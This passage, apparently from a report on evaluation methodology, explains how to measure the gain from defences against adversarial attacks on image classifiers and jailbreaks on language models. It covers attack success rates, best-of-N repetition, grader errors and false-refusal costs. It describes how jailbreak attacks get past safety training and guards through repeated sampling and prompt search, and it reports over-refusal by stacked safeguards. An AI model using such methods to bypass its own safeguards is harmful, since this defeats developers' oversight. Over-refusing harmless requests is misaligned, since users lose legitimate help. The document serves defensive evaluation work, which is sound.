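A useful report names the attacker along with the gain. For the single ResNet-18, it could read: "Compared with default training, adversarial training gained 69 points against a transfer attacker with ten ordinary substitutes and 42 points against a score-based attacker with 500 queries. Both attacks were untargeted, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy fell by 9 points." Someone who expects attackers with robust substitutes, or with 20,000 queries, can see that the figures don't cover those attackers.

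Separate figures matter most when a defence targets one attack, as in the malware study, where training against PGD gave little protection against MalGuise. But developers often need a single number to choose between two models, and there are two reasonable ways to get one.

The first is the worst case. If D and V are the defended and undefended accuracies against attacker type k, the worst-case gain is

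min over k of D(k) − min over k of V(k)

The worst case across attackers is the appropriate measure when attackers can choose their method and will find out which one works. It should include only plausible attackers. If one of them has the weights, the worst case is the white-box result, provided the white-box attack is strong enough. The measure is more informative for a service with secret weights, where a transfer attacker and a query attacker each have something the other lacks.

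The worst-case gain, which is the change in the lowest accuracy across attackers, differs from the smallest gain. For the jointly tuned single network, the gains are 51 and 4 points, but the worst-case gain is 30 points because the lowest accuracy rises from 0% for the default network to 30% for the tuned one. For the five-network ensemble, the lowest accuracy falls from 45% to 44%, so the worst-case gain is −1 point despite a transfer gain of 17 points.

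The tuned ensemble keeps 62% accuracy under one attack and 44% under the other. If an attacker can try both on every picture, accuracy may fall below 44%. The ensemble classifies between 6% and 44% of the pictures correctly under both attacks, depending on how much the failures overlap. To find the actual figure, an evaluator has to run both attacks on the same pictures and count how many it classifies correctly each time.

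The second way is a weighted average, Σ w(k)(D(k) − V(k)), where w(k) is the share of attacks that come from attacker type k. Lowering the single network's learning rate to 0.0001 gains 48 points against transfer attacks and loses 13 against query attacks. The average is positive if more than 21% of attacks are transfer attacks, and it is about 36 points if 80% are.

That figure assumes the mix of attacks stays the same after the defence is added. If attackers can switch, they will use transfer attacks on the default network, reducing its accuracy to 0%, and queries on the defended one, which keeps 13% accuracy. The gain is then 13 points rather than 36. A weighted average is justified only when there is evidence for the weights, such as records of past attacks, and something stops attackers from changing method, such as a strict limit on queries. Records miss attacks that nobody noticed,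 so it's worth checking whether a fairly large change in the weights would change the choice between two models.

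## Measuring the gain of language-model defences

An attack on a language model usually tries to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. The gain from a defence is usually a difference, as it was for Mahmood and colleagues, but between the attacker's success rates rather than the model's accuracies:

gain = attack success rate without the defence − attack success rate with it

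If success falls from 50% to 10%, the gain is 40 percentage points (or 80% as a relative reduction).

A classifier's label can be checked against the correct one, but a language model's written answer needs a grader to judge whether it is harmful. The grader may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model, and all of them make mistakes. There is also no agreed way to measure the size of a change to a prompt, since an attacker may rewrite the whole request. Without such a measure, there is no equivalent of an 8/255 budget and no ratio of perturbation sizes, and the closest thing to a budget is the number of attempts.

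The baseline also differs, because an "undefended" language model has usually had safety training, whereas an ordinary ResNet-50 has had no training against attacks. The gain measures only what the evaluator's defence adds to that safety training, so it depends on how safe the model already was. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put the same guard model, a separate network that classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, around two older open models. On Vicuna-7B, which has little safety training, attack success fell from 74% to 3%, a gain of 71 points. On Llama-2-7B, which refuses much more readily, it fell from 15% to 1%, a gain of about 13 points. The guard cut successful attacks by more than nine tenths in both cases.

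### ASR lift

Safety training also affects how a model answers harmful requests when nobody attacks it. Hong, Wu and colleagues take this into account in *SoK* (October 2025, since revised), a review of prompt security that is unrelated to the backdoor review with the same short title. They define the ASR lift (ASR stands for attack success rate) as

lift = success rate under attack − success rate of the plain request

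Both rates are for the model without an added defence, so the lift measures how much the attack adds, unlike the gain, which measures the reduction due to the defence.

They tested six hosted models, which they could only query, and five local models, which they ran themselves with access to the weights. All 11 faced the same 16 black-box attacks on 100 harmful requests, so the attacker's access is the same in both columns:

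| | Hosted models | Local models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success of the plain request | 10.3% | 36.0% |
| Success under attack | 26.5% | 36.8% |
| Lift | 16.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Requests that the attack turned from safe to harmful | 20.4% | 21.2% |
| Requests that the attack turned from harmful to safe | 4.2% | 20.3% |

The hosted models appear to resist attacks better when judged by success rate under attack, but worse when judged by lift. The two measures conflict because the lift is the difference between the last two rows, apart from rounding. In both groups, about a fifth of the requests drew a harmful answer under attack but not when asked plainly. But on the local models, the attacks also caused almost as many requests to fail that would have succeeded if asked plainly, in some cases because the model couldn't understand the rewritten version. Hong and colleagues don't attribute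 the differences between the groups to access alone, because the hosted models also differ in size, safety training and how their providers run them.

The lift can be negative. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests but only 24.8% of the attacked ones. Tested only on those attacks, even a perfect defence could gain just 24.8 points on average, and the result wouldn't show whether the defence stops the plain requests. An evaluator should therefore include the plain request among the attacks.

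Averages can also hide a strong attack. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers 4.7% of the time on average across 16 attacks, but 41.8% of the time under the worst one. A defence that stopped only that attack would gain 41.8 points against it and less than 3 points on average.

The local models also faced four white-box attacks, which need the model's weights. On Qwen3-8B, one of the local models, these attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time on average, compared with 44.0% for the black-box attacks. A white-box attacker could also run the black-box attacks, so the lower figure reflects the choice of attacks, not the attacker's access. None of these rates describes harmful requests in general, because models had often answered half of the 100 requests in earlier tests and had rarely answered the other half.

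### Seven safeguards and two attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the guard model and six other safeguards one at a time on Vicuna-7B. They ran an adaptive attack three times on each of 100 harmful requests, for 300 attempts per safeguard. Without a safeguard, the attack succeeded in 74% of attempts (95% interval 69% to 79%). With five of the six other safeguards, the success rate stayed within that interval, so they had no clear effect.

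The sixth, a perturbation aggregator, answers several altered copies of each prompt and takes a vote. It lowered the attack success rate to 0.65. The interval for this rate, 0.59 to 0.70, slightly overlaps the undefended one, but the paired results are clearer. Of the 300 attempts, 43 succeeded only without the aggregator and 15 only with it, so the gain is 28/300, or 9.3 percentage points. The paired formula gives a margin of error of about 5 points, which is somewhat too narrow because each request appears three times.

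The researchers then repeated the tests with a different kind of attack that had a much smaller search budget. It tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the original attack. The last two columns below count an attempt as a success if either attack succeeded:

| Safeguard | Larger search | Gain | Smaller search | Gain | Either | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
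| None | 74.0% | | 22.3% | | 76.0% | |
| Guard model | 3.0% | 71.0 | 19.3% | 3.0 | 21.3% | 54.7 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 64.7% | 9.3 | 18.7% | 3.7 | 69.0% | 7.0 |
| System prompt urging refusal | 75.0% | −1.0 | 7.3% | 15.0 | 75.7% | 0.3 |

The guard's gain is 71 points against the larger search but only 3 against the smaller one, partly because the smaller search was weak even against the undefended model. But the smaller search also got past the guard six times as often as the larger one did, which a smaller budget can't explain. The system prompt has the largest gain of the three defences against the smaller search and none against the larger one. Against an attacker who can use both searches, the guard is by far the best defence, with a gain of 55 points.

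The attacks on the defended models also benefited from more searching, because each started with prompts already found for the undefended model and improved them further. On Vicuna this probably made little difference, because the attack on the undefended model had already come close to the best score it could reach. On Llama-2, attack success was 15% without a safeguard and 50% with the aggregator, an apparent robustness gain of −35 points. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the final prompts from the search against the aggregator on both versions, success was 42% without the aggregator and 53% with it. Most of the apparent harm therefore came from better prompts, and the remaining 11 points could be due to chance.

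### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which requests the attacker makes, what access and resources they have, and how the evaluator combines repeated attempts. They argue that two rates can be meaningfully compared if two conditions hold:

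- **Conceptual coherence:** the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing.
- **Measurement validity:** each measured rate is a good estimate of its probability.

They illustrate a lack of coherence with a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one. A larger trial would measure both rates more precisely, but the comparison would still be meaningless.

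The main example is a published comparison in which a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. The researchers generated 392 responses to each request for the new attack and graded the most promising one, but generated only one response for the older attack. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 responses have a 98% chance of including at least one that is. The number of responses alone could explain the gap.

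The choice of test requests can make a measurement invalid before anyone grades an answer. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that many were legitimate questions. Ten of the requests were about political activities, and answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them. A defence tested on such a set can show a gain by refusing questions that the model ought to answer.

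A test of one defence can meet the coherence condition fairly easily, because the evaluator can use the same requests, attacks and number of attempts with and without the defence. Validity is harder to achieve, because the defence may change the answers in ways that affect the grading.

### One attempt, an average or the best of N

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, distinguish several formulas that researchers call the attack success rate. Let s(i, n) be 1 if attempt n on request i succeeds and 0 if it fails, with m requests and N attempts on each. Two of the formulas are

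average over attempts = (1/mN) Σᵢ Σₙ s(i, n)

best of N = (1/m) Σᵢ maxₙ s(i, n)

The average success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and the best-of-N rate is the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. With one attempt per request, the two rates are equal.

Take an invented defence that cuts the chance of success from 20% to 2% on each attempt, for every request. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance on each attempt:

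| Measure | Undefended | Defended | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 20.0% | 2.0% | 18.0 points |
| Average over 100 attempts | 20.0% | 2.0% | 18.0 points |
| Best of 5 | 67.2% | 9.6% | 57.6 points |
| Best of 10 | 89.3% | 18.3% | 71.0 points |
| Best of 50 | 100.0% | 63.6% | 36.4 points |
| Best of 100 | 100.0% | 86.7% | 13.3 points |

The gain at first grows with the number of attempts, because attacks succeed sooner on the undefended model. It then shrinks as they succeed on the defended model too. The comparison needs the same number of attempts on both models. Comparing one attempt on the undefended model with the best of ten on the defended one would give a gain of only 1.7 points.

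The best-of-N gain can't be calculated from the average alone, because it also depends on how success is spread across requests. Suppose another defence fails every time on 2% of the requests and never on the rest. Its average attack success rate is also 2%, but its best-of-100 rate stays at 2%, so its gain is 98 points instead of 13. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect on Llama 2 models. At all but the highest randomness settings, single-attempt success stayed at about 20%, but the best-of-49 rate rose with the randomness because more requests had gained a small chance of success on each attempt.

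Repeating a request raises the success rate much more on some models than on others. Luo and Han sent harmful requests repeatedly, with no attack, and counted a request as a success if any response was harmful. On Vicuna the rate was 58% with 5 queries, 83% with 15, 94% with 36 and 98% with 80. On GPT-4o it rose only from 7% with 5 queries to 11% with 80. The formula above would overestimate the rise on Vicuna. If all requests had the same chance of success, 58% at 5 queries would imply 93% at 15, rather than the measured 83%.

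In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2-7B 50 plain requests. When the model answered each request once, a grader found no harmful answers. When it answered each request 100 times, the same grader found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. A defence tested with one attempt per request could therefore look unnecessary on a model that needs it. The most useful number of attempts to test, N, is the number that the real system would allow, and a curve of gain against N would let readers choose their own N.

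A single response per request also leaves more to chance. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, attacked seven open models and tested four defences on two of them. They used 20 attack prompts per model, with one randomly sampled response to each. Success without a defence was 50% on Mistral-7B and 45% on Llama-3.1-8B, and the gains in percentage points were:

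| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety reminder in the system prompt | 40 | 40 |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | −10 | 40 |
| Keyword filter | 15 | 20 |
| Filter for unusual text | 0 | 0 |

On Mistral-7B, paraphrasing appears to help the attacker, but its gain of −10 points reflects 12 successful attacks out of 20 instead of 10. If the two sets of results are treated as separate samples, the 95% margin is about 31 points, so the result is weak evidence of harm. Niloy and Rahaman give the same caution. Even the safety reminder's 40-point gain on that model has a margin of about 26 points. Averaging many responses to each prompt would remove most of the random variation in the responses, but 20 prompts would still be a small sample of what attackers might try.

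### How grader error changes the gain

Suppose a grader catches a share t of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. If the true success rate is a, then Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate for single attempts is

measured rate = t·a + f·(1 − a)

If t and f are the same with and without the defence, subtracting the two measured rates gives

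measured gain = (t − f) × true gain

A grader with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 therefore turns a true gain of 30 points into a measured gain of 24. This understates the defence's benefit, but an effective defence still shows a positive gain.

The error is more serious when the grader's error rates differ between the two sets of answers. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 0.5, and the grader is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46. This happens if, for instance, the grader counts 90% of true successes and 30% of failures as successes on one system, but 76% and 16% on the other. If these were one model without and with a defence, the defence would appear to lower the success rate by 14 points even though the true rate had not changed.

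A grader can misclassify a refusal because of its wording. Niloy and Rahaman scored their defences with a list of refusal phrases that matched only straight apostrophes. Across the main tests, at least 80 of the 472 responses counted as successful attacks were refusals with curly apostrophes, and 49 of those came from Llama-3.1-8B. The overall attack success rate on that model was 40.8% with the phrase list and 18.4% with a language model as the grader. The 45% baseline in the defence tests may therefore be too high, and part of the 40-point gains on that model may come from refusals that happened to match the list.

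A language model used as a grader may also refuse to grade. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the grader refused on 240 of 8,003 responses, mostly ones where the attack had succeeded. They sent these responses to another grader, which judged 167 of them harmful. Counting the refusals as safe answers would have lowered the measured attack success by 7 to 9 points per defence. The aggregator's gain would hardly have changed, because the error was about the same with and without the aggregator. But under the larger search, the guard model's gain would have dropped from 71 points to 63. The undefended rate would have fallen from 74% to 66%, while the guard's rate would have stayed at 3% because few harmful answers got through and the grader never refused on its results.

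Whether a defence appears to help can depend on the grader. Hong and colleagues tested RPO, which adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt. Its gain was −3.2 points with their main grader, 0.8 with the HarmBench classifier and 2.0 with a check for refusal phrases. With the main grader, RPO turned a safe answer into a harmful one on 17.7% of attacked requests, so it must have done the reverse on about 14.5% to give a net loss of 3.2 points.

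The instructions to the grader also affect the score. Hong and colleagues gave the HarmBench grader the same saved answers twice, once with the original request and once with the attack prompt. For answers from four versions of one attack, it marked 3% to 18% as harmful with the original request and 83% to 94% with the attack prompt. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar gap between graders, with one attack scoring 96.0% using a list of refusal phrases and 2.7% using a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many of the answers contained no refusal but only repeated the request.

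Best-of-N scoring magnifies the effect of a grader's false alarms, because an attack counts as successful if any of its N attempts is flagged. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 such answers. A defence that stopped every attack would then show an attack success rate of 63%, and its measured gain couldn't exceed 37 points.

Human labels help show how large these errors are. One of the two researchers in the layered-safeguards study labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. Most were hard cases, on which the grader had refused or given inconsistent answers. The researcher judged 494 harmful, compared with 402 for the automated graders. Using the human labels where they existed raised measured attack success by up to 6 points, depending on the safeguard. That is far too little to explain the guard's 71-point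 gain, but it is a large share of the aggregator's 9 points. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Niloy and Rahaman have yet validated their graders against human labels. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the grader's errors separately for each system. For a gain, that means one set of errors for the defended answers and another for the undefended ones.

### The cost in refusals and helpfulness

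A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so a gain means little without a measure of how well the model still answers harmless requests. Hong and colleagues measured this alongside the gain. The first three defences below ran on the hosted models and the last on the local ones, and all changes are in percentage points:

| Defence | Gain | Multiple-choice accuracy | Following instructions | Refusals of harmless requests |
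| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output filter | 23.8 | −60.6 | −54.1 | +29.5 |
| Back-translation | 22.0 | −78.5 | −60.0 | +2.6 |
| Randomized smoothing | 3.8 | −2.8 | −9.7 | +0.4 |
| Risk-based routing | 31.0 | −4.0 | −9.9 | +2.3 |

The output filter used simple lists of phrases, so its losses don't show that all output filters would lose as much. Back-translation, which reconstructs the request from the model's answer, caused few extra refusals on open-ended requests but ruined many answers, so counting only refusals would miss most of the damage. Risk-based routing, which assesses the request before the model answers, had a large gain with a much smaller loss. Niloy and Rahaman didn't measure how often the safety reminder led to refusals of harmless requests, so any loss that came with its 40-point gains is unknown.

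Combining safeguards can cause many more false refusals while stopping few additional attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent Vicuna 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. The model refused 8% with no defence, 26% with the guard alone, and 83% with all seven safeguards. Under the larger search, attack success was 3% with the guard alone and 2% with all seven. The other six safeguards therefore added 57 points of false refusals and lowered attack success by about 1 point, which could be chance.

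These effects are hard to predict from separate tests. The combined system refused 83% of the harmless requests, although only 60% were refused by at least one safeguard on its own. The gain was also smaller than predicted. The attack beat each of the six safeguards other than the guard separately on 47% of requests, but it succeeded on 57% when the six were combined, so the gain was 17 points instead of the predicted 27. Developers who combine defences therefore need to test the whole system against attacks.

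The break-even formula for image classifiers gives a rough way to weigh the guard's gain against its false refusals. The guard raises false refusals by 18 points and gains 71 points against the larger search. If a harmful answer and a false refusal are equally bad, the guard is worth having when more than 20% of requests are attacks. If a harmful answer is 20 times as bad, that threshold falls to about 1%, or to 23% if the gain is only the 3 points measured against the smaller search. Ordinary requests look less like harmful ones than these 100 did, so false refusals should be rarer in normal use and the thresholds lower.
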